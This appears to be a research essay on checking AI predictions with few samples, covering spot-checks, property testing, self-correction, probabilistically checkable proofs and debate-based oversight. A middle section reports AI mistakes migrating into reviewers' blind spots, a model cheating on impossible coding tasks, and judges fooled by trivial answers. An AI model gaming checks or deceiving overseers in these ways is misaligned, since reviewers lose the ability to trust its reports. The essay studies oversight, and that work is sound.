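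If the method held false passes to 5%, the reviewer could treat it as a judge with a catch rate of 95% and would need 314 predictions instead of 299, most of them judged without a load test. But the guarantee requires far too many predictions for a spot-check. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the false-pass rate stays below α plus a margin that shrinks as the number of false predictions grows. With a 10% referral rate, a step size of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the margin is still about 34 percentage points after 1,000 false predictions. A concept with a 1% error rate would have to make 100,000 predictions to produce 1,000 false ones. The method may work better than its guarantee, since error rates in the experiments settled near their 15% target. Even so, it is more suited to monitoring a concept in daily use than to certifying one beforehand.

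*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the method to several cheap checks with different prices and strengths. Its program picks one check for each answer, increasingly choosing those that have matched the expert's verdicts at low cost. Over time it does nearly as well as the best single check, and in the paper's experiments it did better than either cheap check alone. Using several checks helps when one is good at easy questions and another at hard ones.

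Both guarantees hold only on average over all cases. If 5% of the weak designs are for windy sites, the simulation could pass every one of them and still meet a 5% limit on false passes.

### Failures that always look right

The reviewer who needed 373 tests caught 80% of failures of every kind. Suppose instead that the reviewer notices every broken beam but no hairline cracks. If 20% of past failures were cracks, the catch rate is still 80%. But if a new concept's failures are all cracks, it will pass all 373 tests even if half of its designs are weak. Running more tests or asking the same reviewer to look again won't help.

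Bowkis and colleagues argue that training tends to push an AI's mistakes into such blind spots. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so training discourages mistakes that reviewers can see but leaves alone, or even rewards, mistakes they can't. This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 mistakes, of which reviewers can see 800. Training removes 95% of the visible ones and none of the others, leaving 40 visible and 200 invisible. The total has fallen about fourfold, from 1,000 to 240, but to the reviewers it seems to have fallen twentyfold. Their catch rate has dropped from 80% to 17%, so ruling out an error rate of 1% now takes 1,796 checks. A reviewer who still relied on the old catch rate would stop at 373.

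Bowkis and colleagues give two more reasons to expect blind spots. AI systems may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. AI judges may also share blind spots with the AI they judge if both learned from the same data or are copies of the same model.

The paper argues for this but doesn't measure it. It cites many examples of bad behavior in current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. But people caught those cases, so they can't be used to estimate how many go unnoticed.

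#### Planting errors

Secretly mixing known failures into the sample gives an estimate of the reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer catches 48 of 60, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 69%. Planning for 69% instead of 80% raises the number of tests needed from 373 to about 430. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI safety research, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

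The result applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and those may be easier to catch than real ones. Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 science questions. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model. It accepted 15% of the 47 wrong answers that Sonnet gave without being told to. The comparison is rough because 47 is a small sample and those answers probably came from harder questions, but I'd still treat a catch rate from planted errors as an optimistic estimate.

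#### Using different judges

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of failures. Both will miss 4% of failures if their mistakes are independent, and 20% if they miss the same ones. A reviewer can plant errors to see which case is closer to the truth, at least for the kinds of error planted. Out of 100 planted errors, the reviewer would expect both judges to miss about four in the first case and 20 in the second.

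Judges from different developers, trained on different data, are more likely to overlook different errors. At least one judge should also play no part in training the AI, so that the AI has no chance to learn what that judge overlooks. Cases on which the judges disagree should be examined more closely. *Checking the Checkers* reports that answers on which AI verifiers disagreed were mostly wrong.

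However, some tricks work on many judges. According to the same survey, Llama-3-70B accepted answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase about 81% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted them about 67% of the time. These are older models from different companies. Larger judges weren't consistently harder to fool, but judges trained only to classify answers as right or wrong were fooled less often.

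#### Measuring outcomes

The best defense against a judge's mistakes is to choose predictions whose outcomes nobody has to judge. An AI may learn to write reports that engineers approve of, but a weak bridge will still sag under a load. A sensor that records the sag can have blind spots too, but training the AI on human approval doesn't make its mistakes more likely to fall in them.

Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about science in general. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible "ether", and gave up the idea only after experiments contradicted it and a better theory emerged. Researchers have been slower to correct mistakes in fields where tests are harder to carry out, such as psychology. In AI safety, the decisive test may be too dangerous to run.

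When only some outcomes can be measured, reviewers can judge those cases before seeing the measurements and then compare the two. This gives a catch rate for real errors instead of planted ones. Applying that rate to the remaining cases assumes that the reviewers judge them equally well, which is hardest to justify when the cases can't be measured because they are unusual or dangerous.

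## Using links between predictions to learn more from each check

If the predictions are unrelated, ruling out an error rate of ε always takes about 1/ε checks. Known links between predictions can let one check settle several of them. Suppose the million braced designs fall into 10,000 families of 100, and the designs in each family differ only in span. An engineer who doesn't understand "braced" can still judge that if the longest bridge in a family survives the load test, the 99 shorter ones will too. Testing the longest bridge can therefore settle all 100 predictions.

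How much this helps depends on where the weak designs are. If 10,000 designs are weak and each is the longest in its family, a reviewer who runs 299 ordinary random tests will still miss them all 5% of the time, while one who tests only the longest designs will find a weak one on the first try. If the 10,000 weak designs fill 100 whole families, only 1% of the families are bad, and the reviewer needs about 300 tests with either method.

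Besides reducing the number of tests needed, some links let a reviewer check an AI's answers against each other when nobody knows the correct answers, or extend a result from most cases to every case. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies which links make this possible.

### What a property tester promises

A property tester treats the AI's answers as one large object, such as a ranking of a million designs or a program that gives a number for every input. It checks whether the whole object has some property, such as being in order. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, measures an object's distance from the property by the smallest share of its places that would have to change for it to have the property. An object is ε-far if that share is at least ε.

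The tester reads a few places in an object, chosen partly at random. It should accept an object that has the property and, with high probability, reject one that is ε-far from having it. The guarantee doesn't cover objects in between, so the tester may accept one that nearly has the property.

Goldreich describes several situations where that is acceptable. Reading the whole object may be impossible, or people may know in advance that the objects they check are either perfect or very bad. A near miss may be almost as useful as the real thing, or easy to repair. People can also run the tester before a full check, which saves work if bad objects are common.

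For some properties, though, a tester can meet the definition by accepting every string without reading it. One of Goldreich's examples is the property of containing an even number of ones, for strings of zeros and ones. Changing any single digit in a string with an odd number of ones makes the number even, so no string of more than 100 digits is 1%-far from the property.

### Which designs to compare in a ranking

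Suppose an AI ranks the million designs from weakest to strongest, and the reviewer can measure a design's strength by loading it until it breaks. A design's position in the ranking depends on the strength of the other designs, so the reviewer has to compare designs to check it.

Comparing random neighbors seems natural, but it can fail badly. Take the numbers 1 to 8 with the two halves swapped:

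5 6 7 8 1 2 3 4

In the list 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4, only one neighboring pair, 8 and 1, is out of order, but half of the numbers must be removed to leave the rest sorted. In a sorted list of a million numbers with its halves swapped, checking 299 random neighboring pairs would miss the one out-of-order pair 99.97% of the time.

Comparing two random entries from anywhere in the list catches this fault about half the time. But Rubinfeld, in *Monotonicity testing*, gives a list that defeats this check too:

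2 1 4 3 6 5 8 7 …

Here the list is again half wrong, but the only pairs out of order are partners such as 2 and 1. A random pair from a million entries is a pair of partners about once in a million tries.

Checking both neighboring pairs and pairs from anywhere in the list isn't enough either. If you divide a million sorted numbers into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 and swap the halves of each block, about 0.1% of neighboring pairs and 0.05% of all pairs will be out of order. The list will pass 299 random checks of each kind about 64% of the time, even though half its numbers would have to be moved to sort it.

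Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999), in *Spot-Checkers*, call the choice of pairs crucial. One of their checkers works like this:

1. Pick a random position and read the value there.
2. Look that value up by binary search, as if its position were unknown. Compare it with the middle entry, keep the left half of the list if it is smaller or the right half if it is larger, and repeat.
3. Reject the list if the search doesn't end at the position picked.
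4. Repeat with new random positions, and accept the list if every search succeeds.

In the swapped list of eight, suppose the checker picks the sixth position, which holds a 2. The search starts at the fourth position, which holds an 8, so it goes left and never finds the 2. The same happens to every number in the right half, so a search for a randomly picked number exposes the fault half the time, and five such searches all miss it about 3% of the time.

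The proof that this works for every list is short. Call an entry good if its search succeeds, and take any two good entries. Their searches start at the same middle entry and follow the same path until they part at some entry, the pivot. The entry further left in the list went left there, or was the pivot itself, and the other went right, or was the pivot itself. The left one is therefore smaller. So the good entries are all in order, and deleting the others leaves a sorted list. If the list is ε-far from sorted, at least a fraction ε of its entries must be bad, and each random search finds a bad one with probability at least ε. (This assumes that no two values are equal, but the checker can break ties by position.)

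The zero-failure rule now applies to searches instead of single checks. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the checker needs 299 searches. Each search of a million entries reads at most 20 entries, because halving a million 20 times leaves less than one. The total is therefore at most 5,980 readings. In general, the checker needs about (log n)/ε readings for a list of n entries. Ergün and colleagues prove that any checker that works by comparing entries needs at least on the order of log n comparisons. Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, gives the best known bound as log(εn)/ε, which is slightly lower here.

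If each reading is an hour-long load test, 5,980 readings would take nearly three years. A reviewer who only wants to rule out a ranking that is 10% wrong could use 29 searches, which take at most 580 tests. A correctly ordered ranking could still leave designs out, so the reviewer should also pick random designs from the original catalogue and search for them in the ranking, as Ergün and colleagues do for sorting programs.

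### Checking sums without an answer key

A reviewer can also test an AI using only its own answers, without the measurements of real strength that the ranking test needs. For example, as long as a bridge bends elastically, its sag under two loads together is the sum of its sags under each load alone. The reviewer can ask the AI to predict all three sags and check whether they add up.

Mathematicians call a function f linear in this sense if

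f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for every x and y. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, used this equation to test programs, in what is now known as the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test:

1. Pick two inputs x and y at random.
2. Ask the program for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Reject if the first two answers don't add up to the third.
4. Repeat with new random inputs, and accept if the sums always match.

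The test is simplest in clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, so x + y is always a valid input. Suppose a program should multiply by 7 on a clock with 101 hours, numbered 0 to 100. For x = 20 it should return 39, because 140 − 101 = 39. For y = 90 it should return 24. The sum of 20 and 90 is 9, for which the program should return 63, the sum of 39 and 24. If the program returns 40 for the first input, the two outputs add up to 64 instead of 63, and the program fails the test. The reviewer can't tell which of the three outputs is wrong, but can run the test without knowing how to multiply by 7.

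In *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, Goldreich (2016) works out how often the test catches a bad program. Let r be the share of inputs on which f differs from the nearest linear function.

- The chance that f is wrong at x is r. The chance that it is wrong at x and also at y or x + y is at most 2r². So f is wrong at x alone with probability at least r − 2r².
- When exactly one of the three answers is wrong, the sum can't match, because the three right answers would have matched.
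- The same holds for y alone and for x + y alone. These three cases never happen together, so their probabilities add up.

Each round therefore rejects with probability at least

3r − 6r².

With r = 1%, each round has a 2.94% chance of catching the program, so 101 rounds give a 95% chance. That takes 303 answers from the program, about as many as the 299 checks in an ordinary spot-check, but the reviewer never has to find out any of the right answers.

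The formula is no use for very bad programs, since it falls to zero at r = ½. Goldreich cites a separate result that if r is at least a quarter, each round rejects with probability at least 2/9. *Lecture 12* (Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, 2026) describes a function that is rejected at the lowest rate that result allows. It returns 0, 1 or −1 when dividing the input by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, respectively. The nearest linear function always returns 0, so two thirds of the answers are wrong, but a round rejects only when x and y both leave remainder 1 or both leave remainder 2, which happens 2/9 of the time. Even then, 12 rounds are enough to catch the function 95% of the time.

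*A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2015) adapts the test to ordinary whole numbers, which don't wrap around. The program being tested should multiply its input by a fixed number b. The test uses only additions and multiplications of b by a power of two, which in binary means writing zeros after b. This is faster than comparing the program with a second multiplication program, because nobody knows a way to multiply as fast as adding. The number of checks doesn't depend on how large the inputs are, but it is higher than for clock arithmetic. For a 75% chance of catching a program that is wrong on an eighth of its inputs, the test runs 96 checks of one kind and about 709 of another.

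The program has to be final before the test starts. An AI that sees all three questions together can add its first two answers to get the third, so it will pass no matter how wrong those two are. The reviewer can prevent this by having the developer commit to a program in advance or by asking each question in a separate session.

### Correcting wrong answers

A program that passes 101 rounds probably agrees with some linear function, g, on at least 99% of inputs. But its wrong answers may all be on the inputs that matter most. Rerunning the program on the same input doesn't help, because a program that answers 40 for the input 20 will do so every time.

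Self-correction gets around this by never asking about the input itself. To find g(x), the reviewer picks a random y and calculates

f(x + y) − f(y).

Because y is random, each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any number on the clock. For each input, the program has at most a 1% chance of giving a wrong answer, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. In the example, y = 90 gives 63 − 24 = 39, the right answer for 20, even though the program always gets 20 wrong.

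The reviewer can repeat this with new values of y and take the most common result. With five such votes, the majority is wrong only if at least three votes are wrong, which happens at most about 0.008% of the time. This bound holds for every input, so it still applies if someone asks only about the program's worst inputs. An ordinary spot-check can't guarantee this, because it doesn't show where the remaining errors are.

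The corrected answers may still come from the wrong linear function. For example, a program that predicts zero sag for every load passes all 101 rounds, because 0 + 0 = 0. A single outside measurement can expose this error. On a clock with a prime number of hours, such as 101, every linear function multiplies its input by a fixed number. If g matches the truth at any one input other than zero, it multiplies by the right number and is right everywhere. The reviewer should compare the measurement with the corrected answer for that input, because the program's direct answer could be one of its few wrong ones. The argument assumes that the truth is linear, which the test can't establish.

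### Why two polynomials can't differ only rarely

A polynomial is a sum of powers of x multiplied by fixed numbers, such as x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, and its degree is the highest power. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree on at most d inputs. The reason is that their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d, and one that isn't always zero can be zero at no more than d points. In a field of size q, a number system with q elements such as a clock with a prime number q of hours, they therefore agree on at most a fraction

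d/q

of the inputs.

For example, suppose an AI's formula and the true one are both polynomials of degree at most 10, with arithmetic done modulo the prime 1,000,003. If the formulas differ at all, they differ on at least 999,993 of the 1,000,003 inputs, so comparing them at one random input misses the difference with probability at most 10/1,000,003, or about 0.001%. Footbridge designs aren't linked in this way, so a catalogue of a million could contain just 1,000 weak ones.

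Computer scientists call this polynomial identity testing, and it is useful for checking algebra. Say an AI claims that

(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) = x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6.

A reviewer can put in a random number instead of multiplying out the left side. At x = 10, both sides are 504. If the right side were wrong but still had degree 3 or less, it could match the left side for at most three values of x. With 50 factors, the algebra would take pages, but the check would still take only a few minutes. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives a similar bound for polynomials in several variables.

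If the AI supplies answers instead of a formula, they may not come from a polynomial, and a table of answers can match a polynomial everywhere except on 1,000 inputs. The reviewer then has to test for the structure first. *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) extended self-testing and self-correction to polynomials. Eleven values determine a polynomial of degree 10, so if a twelfth doesn't fit the others, at least one of the twelve is wrong. To correct the answer at x, the reviewer picks a random spacing r, asks for the values at x + r, x + 2r, and so on up to x + 11r, and calculates the value at x from them. If 1% of the answers are wrong, this calculation can be wrong up to 11% of the time, compared with 2% in the linear case. Taking the majority of five such calculations lowers that limit to about 1.1%.

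### When the reviewer can't choose the questions

The sorted-list checker looks up particular entries, and the linearity test picks x and y, then looks up the function's value at x + y. A reviewer who has only old records of whichever bridges someone happened to test can't choose which cases to check.

In the ranking 2 1 4 3 6 5 …, each pair of neighbors is swapped, so a random sample reveals the fault only if it contains both members of some pair. With a million entries, a 95% chance of that takes about 2,450 random entries. Five binary searches read at most 100 entries and have a slightly better chance of finding the fault. With a trillion entries, random sampling needs about 2.4 million entries, while the binary searches read at most 200.

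Dall'Agnol, Gur and Lachish (2020), in *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms*, prove a general limit on this loss. If a tester needs only a fixed number q of chosen queries, however large the object, then random samples can also do the job without covering the whole object. The number of samples needed is at most about n raised to the power

1 − 1/(q² log² q),

up to a constant factor in the fraction, and the sample-based tester only promises to reject objects that are twice as far from the property. Even that can be a large number. An exponent of 0.9, for example, would mean about 250,000 entries out of a million. For some properties, no method can do much better.

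The gap varies greatly from one property to another. In this table, n is the number of entries in the list or the number of yes-or-no features that describe a design. The table omits constants and some smaller factors. For the sorted list and the checklist, it also omits how the number of random samples depends on ε.

| Property | Chosen queries | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| The list is sorted | (log n)/ε | √n |
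| Adding a feature never turns a yes into a no | √n/ε² | 2^(√n/ε) |
| The concept is a checklist of features | 1/ε | log n |
| A straight line separates yes from no | 1/ε | 1/ε |

The second property is monotonicity. "Braced" would have it if adding a crossbeam, a cable or any other listed feature never made a braced design unbraced. Naik's *Quantum Copy Complexity of Testing Monotonicity and Other Properties* (2026) is mainly about quantum computers but also lists the best bounds for ordinary ones. With four times as many features, testing for monotonicity takes roughly twice as many chosen queries, while the number of random samples needed is roughly squared. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (2025) shows that the number of chosen queries can't grow much more slowly than this.

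The AI might claim that a straight line separates the braced designs from the rest on a chart of span and weight. Random samples test this claim as well as chosen queries do. Raskhodnikova's tester picks random points, then draws the smallest convex shape around the braced designs and another around the rest. If the two shapes overlap, no straight line can separate the groups. With ε = 1%, about 1,850 random points give at least a 76% chance of catching a chart that is ε-far from having such a line.

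#### Which designs count as typical

A checklist is perhaps the most natural form for a coined concept. "Braced" might just mean that a design has cross-ties, a steel deck and no central pillar. About 1/ε chosen queries can test whether the AI's labels follow some such checklist, however many features there are. But this result assumes that every combination of features is equally likely. A checklist with seven requirements then covers only 0.8% of designs, so a rule that labels no design braced differs from it on only that 0.8%. Any set of labels that marks so few designs as braced will probably pass the test, whether or not it follows a checklist.

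Real catalogues don't contain every combination equally often. A reviewer could try to confirm the assumption from samples, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) points this out and introduces testers that may abstain and give no verdict if the assumption is false but, with high probability, don't give a wrong one. For checklists, such a tester still needs only about 1/ε queries, compared with about the cube root of n for one that must reach a verdict under any distribution. For monotonicity, the option to abstain helps less, and the number of queries still grows exponentially with a power of n.

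### Where the links come from

To use these methods, the reviewer needs to know that both the AI's answers and the real quantities have the required structure. The reviewer can check whether the answers add up from the answers alone, but needs a proof, an established theory or outside measurements to tell whether the real quantities do.

The links between predictions are proven for multiplication, but for sagging bridges they rest on well-tested physics that holds only while the bridge bends elastically. A bridge that is about to collapse usually no longer bends elastically, so an AI could pass the sum test for light loads and still be wrong about which designs survive the load test.

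Most coined concepts come with neither a proof nor a theory. The AI's claim that braced designs survive doesn't imply that the result for one design has any bearing on another. The AI could propose links, and an engineer may find some of them easy to accept, like the one between long and short spans. If nobody can vouch for a proposed link, the reviewer can treat it as another claim and check it by sampling.

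However, checking a link between real outcomes by sampling saves no work. To check that shorter bridges survive whenever the longest bridge in their family does, the reviewer would have to load-test randomly chosen shorter bridges. The reviewer could instead bound the error rate without the link by load-testing 299 randomly chosen designs.

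## Proofs written so that random checks expose any error

If an AI supports its claim with a formal proof, it can create links itself by rewriting the proof so that each part depends on many others. A mistake anywhere then shows up in many places.

Random checks can easily miss an error in an ordinary proof. Suppose exactly one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong. Each random draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that step, so a reviewer needs 2,995 draws for a 95% chance of finding it, about three times as many steps as reading the whole proof once. A reviewer who never draws the same step twice still needs 950. A catalogue with one weak design in 1,000 may still be useful, but one wrong step can make a proof worthless. Sudan (2009), in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, gives the example of the familiar "proofs" that 1 = 2, which depend on a single hidden error.

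### What the PCP theorem guarantees

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a string of zeros and ones that a program called the verifier checks by reading a few randomly chosen places. Two papers from 1992 proved the PCP theorem, which Arora surveys in *How NP Got a New Definition*. The theorem applies to any claim of the form "this statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols", where a formal proof follows fixed rules that a computer can check.

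- If the claim is true, there is a string that the verifier always accepts, and a computer can produce it mechanically from the formal proof.
- If the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever string it receives.
- The number of bits that the verifier reads is constant, so a proof of a million pages takes no more reading than one of ten pages.

Each further round with fresh random numbers halves the risk of accepting a false claim. Five rounds bring it to 1/32, or about 3%.

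Later work reduced the number of bits read per round to three. According to Sudan, each round of Johan Håstad's three-bit version catches a false claim almost half the time, so five rounds read only 15 bits. In Arora's statement of this version, it may also reject a correct proof, but the probability can be made as small as one likes.

The guarantee concerns whether the claim is true, not whether the proof string is free of errors. If the claim is true but the AI made a mistake while rewriting the proof, the verifier may accept the faulty string, and the reviewer still ends up believing something true.

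A verifier that reads only a few bits of a proof may still do a lot of work, because it must also process the claim and calculate which places to read. Sudan describes a related kind of proof for which, under suitable conditions, the verifier's total running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length.

### How one false step spoils many places

The simplest construction is far too wasteful to use, but it shows how the rewriting works. It has four steps.

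First, a program translates the claim into equations about a list of unknown bits, which stand for the contents of the proof. Each equation covers one small piece of the reasoning, and the arithmetic wraps around, so 1 + 1 = 0. If the claim has no proof, every choice of bits breaks at least one equation, but perhaps only one in 1,000. Checking random equations would therefore be no better than checking random steps.

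In the second step, the AI encodes its bits. It lists every possible group of them and records whether the group contains an odd number of ones (1) or an even number (0). Here are the encodings of 101 and 100, which differ only in the third bit:

| Bits in the group | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
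| Encoding of 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The encodings disagree on the four groups that contain the third bit. The lecture notes *NP ⊆ PCP(poly(n), O(1))* prove that the encodings of any two different strings disagree in exactly half of all places. Given a bit on which the strings differ, each group that lacks it can be paired with the same group plus that bit. Adding the bit changes whether the two encodings agree, so they disagree on exactly one group in each pair.

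The third step tests whether the AI's string is close to a valid encoding. In a valid encoding, the entries for two groups add up to the entry for the bits that are in one group but not both. The verifier can check this with the linearity test. A string that passes enough rounds is probably close to a valid encoding, and it can't be close to two, because any two valid encodings differ in half their places. The string therefore commits the AI to one choice of bits. Self-correction lets the verifier read that encoding reliably even if the AI has altered a few entries.

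The fourth step tests all the constraints at once. The verifier flips a coin for each equation and adds up the equations whose coins land heads. If the AI's bits satisfy every equation, they also satisfy the sum. If they break at least one, the sum comes out wrong exactly half the time, because including or leaving out a broken equation changes whether the sum is right, however the other coins land. A single broken equation among 1,000 therefore shows up in half of the checks. The encoding has an entry for the group of bits in the sum, so the verifier only has to look up one entry.

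These checks will probably expose a false claim however the AI writes the proof. If the AI encodes any choice of bits correctly, the random sums expose a broken equation. If it alters a few entries to hide this, self-correction undoes the changes, and if it alters many, the linearity test will probably catch it.

The equations for a real proof must also multiply pairs of bits, because equations that only add can't express every kind of reasoning. The AI therefore supplies a second encoding, which encodes the products of all pairs of bits. To check that these products come from the bits in the first encoding, the verifier multiplies the first encoding's entries for two random groups and compares the result with the matching entry in the second. If the second encodes the wrong products, each comparison has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the error.

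### Making the rewritten proof short enough

For 1,000 bits, the first encoding alone would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. The PCP theorem guarantees a string whose length is only a fixed power of the original proof's length, and making the string that short was the hard part. In their textbook *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak quote a 1988 paper in which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis doubted that something like this was possible. They argued that computation is "an inherently unstable, non-robust mathematical object", in which an insignificant change can reverse the outcome.

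The original proof of the theorem uses polynomials for the main encoding, because two different low-degree polynomials also disagree almost everywhere and their encodings are much shorter. At first the verifier must read long answers from this encoding. A second PCP then checks those answers without reading them in full, and the process repeats. In Sudan's outline, the answers shrink from length n to about (log n)², then to about (log log n)², and finally to a constant. Each stage lowers the chance of catching a false claim by a fixed factor, but extra rounds of checking can make up for this.

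A later proof by Irit Dinur starts with short answers and a tiny chance of catching an error. It repeatedly transforms the constraints, each time doubling the share that are broken, up to a fixed ceiling. Each transformation first multiplies that share by any chosen factor, which makes the answers longer. It then shortens the answers, which divides the share by a fixed number, however long the answers had become. If that number is 100, multiplying by 200 first gives a net doubling. With 1,000 constraints, ten doublings are enough to reach the ceiling, and each lengthens the set of constraints by only a constant factor.

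Proof length remained a serious obstacle for years. Sudan estimated that Håstad's three-bit version turned a proof of length n into one longer than n^100. By 2009, other versions had cut the length to about n times a power of log n, but their verifiers had to read more bits.

### What the check certifies

Before the AI can do the encoding, someone has to state the claim precisely, and the AI needs a formal proof of it. Arora warns journal editors that the method can't handle proofs in ordinary English. Where a formal proof exists, a computer can often check every step. A PCP is useful when that full check would take more computing time than the reviewer has.

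As with a list of predictions, the AI must fix its string before the verifier chooses where to read. To do this, it can publish the root of a hash tree, then open only the places the verifier requests. The guarantee then holds only against an AI that can't break the hash function. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) traces efficient proofs with this kind of guarantee back to work by Kilian and Micali in the 1990s. Such systems, known as SNARGs or SNARKs, are already widely used.

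For the footbridges, an AI might prove that every design meeting its definition of "braced" withstands the standard load in a certain computer model. With a PCP, the reviewer could become confident that this theorem is true without anyone following the proof. But the PCP certifies only the theorem as stated, and doesn't show that the coined definition captures what people care about. The theorem doesn't cover wind if the model leaves it out, and it is true but useless if the definition is so strict that no possible design meets it. The reviewer can reduce this problem by asking for a theorem in familiar terms, without the word "braced", such as "every design on this list withstands this load in this model".

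### When a step needs a human answer

Many claims about AI behavior depend on questions like "Would a careful engineer accept this weld?" These questions can't be answered with an equation, only by consulting a source such as a person, a laboratory experiment or a database. Computer scientists call such a source an oracle.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the PCP theorem is false for computations that may consult an arbitrary oracle. Suppose the oracle is human judgment, and a verdict depends on 1,000 human answers and changes if any one of them does. The AI can encode its record of the answers so that any later change shows up throughout the encoding, but the encoding can't show whether the record matched what people would say. With no further assumptions, the reviewer has to ask nearly all 1,000 questions again,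 so protocols for overseeing AI can't rely on such encodings alone.

#### Random cases of the reviewer's own

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) describes PAC verification, in which a reviewer uses cases drawn independently of the AI to check its prediction rule. The AI claims that no rule of the same kind does much better. The reviewer can estimate the rule's error rate by sampling, but this isn't enough to check the claim, because an error rate of 15% may be excellent or terrible depending on what the best rule could achieve.

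The AI can help by supplying evidence that every rule of that kind makes mistakes. Suppose the rules all have the form "a design survives if it weighs at least t tonnes". The AI points out that 10% of all designs weigh under 5 tonnes and survive, while another 10% weigh over 8 tonnes and collapse. Any choice of t misclassifies all of at least one group, so every such rule has an error rate of at least 10%. The reviewer can confirm the group sizes with a small random sample. Evidence of this kind may prove only that the best rule's error rate is at least half its true value, so the protocol guarantees an error rate of at most about twice the best.

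To check a rule with d separate cut-offs instead of one, the reviewer needs roughly √d labeled cases, while learning a good rule from scratch takes roughly d. With 10,000 cut-offs, that means hundreds of cases rather than tens of thousands, depending on the constants. For another family of rules, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that checking takes almost as many cases as learning. In a third result, the AI can choose which cases to ask about, but the reviewer has only random ones. The reviewer has the AI look up many answers, including some the reviewer already knows from the random cases, which expose an AI that lies.

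They also suggest using the method before switching on a powerful AI. People would rate a random selection of its hypothetical actions, and a separate program would use the ratings to check the AI's claim that it is nearly as good as any available alternative. Nobody would need to write down a formula for human preferences. But if all the alternatives were bad, a bad AI could pass.

#### Two AIs, one of them honest

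Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead rely on competition. Two AIs argue opposite sides, and the protocol assumes that whichever has the correct side argues honestly. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The first AI writes out every step of its reasoning, including the answers it expects people to give.
2. The second AI points to a step that it considers wrong.
3. A person judges that step, given the earlier parts it relies on. The first AI wins if the step is right, and the second wins if it is wrong.

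If the first AI's conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong, and an honest opponent can find that step by redoing the work. The opponent's search replaces random sampling, so one human judgement is enough whether the argument has 1,000 steps or a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the debate "doubly efficient" because both the reviewer and the honest AI have a manageable amount of work. The honest AI needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and it can still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

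The method requires reasoning that people could check in full if they had enough time, which is a serious restriction for a concept nobody can follow. A load test can settle a disputed step like "this design survives", but a person can't judge "this design is braced" unless the AI can break the definition of "braced" into smaller questions that a person understands.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows how to choose between competing models with the help of two AIs, at least one of which is honest. Suppose the concepts "braced" and "tied" each predict which designs will survive. To find the better one to within about a percentage point, a reviewer working alone would need on the order of 10,000 load tests. With two AIs, the reviewer needs at most one. The reviewer sends both AIs the same 10,000 random designs and asks for the true result of each test. If their reports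 agree everywhere, the results are correct, because at least one AI is honest. If they differ, the reviewer load-tests one disputed design and uses all the results from the AI that got it right.

This relies heavily on the honest AI never being mistaken. Suppose its simulation is wrong about ten designs, and the dishonest AI gets those right but lies about ten others. A randomly chosen disagreement then has an even chance of discrediting the honest AI.

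Canetti and colleagues also cover models that differ so rarely that a random sample would show no difference. In this situation, the two AIs help the reviewer sample at random from the cases on which the models disagree. One test of the truth is still enough to choose a model whose error rate is, proportionally, at most slightly higher than the better model's. However, the AIs' work may grow exponentially with the length of the inputs, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol can avoid this.

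#### One AI and a verdict that tolerates mistakes

An honest opponent may not be available, especially if both AIs come from the same developer. Chen, Kalai and Xi remove the need for one by assuming that the verdict is robust, meaning it stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change.

The AI records all the questions and answers and proves that the verdict follows from them. The reviewer then asks people a few of those questions again, chosen at random. Suppose the verdict depends on 1,000 answers and would stay the same if up to 5% of them changed. If 59 randomly chosen questions all get answers that match the recorded ones, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, too few to change the verdict. As in an ordinary spot-check, the number of human answers needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of answers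 that can be wrong without changing the verdict.

When later questions depend on earlier answers, the AI could adjust its earlier answers slightly to justify whichever later questions suit it. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the AI send a short checksum of each layer of questions and answers at the start. In one version of the protocol, the number of human answers also grows with the number of layers. Another version keeps that number near 1/ε but protects only against AIs with limited computing power.

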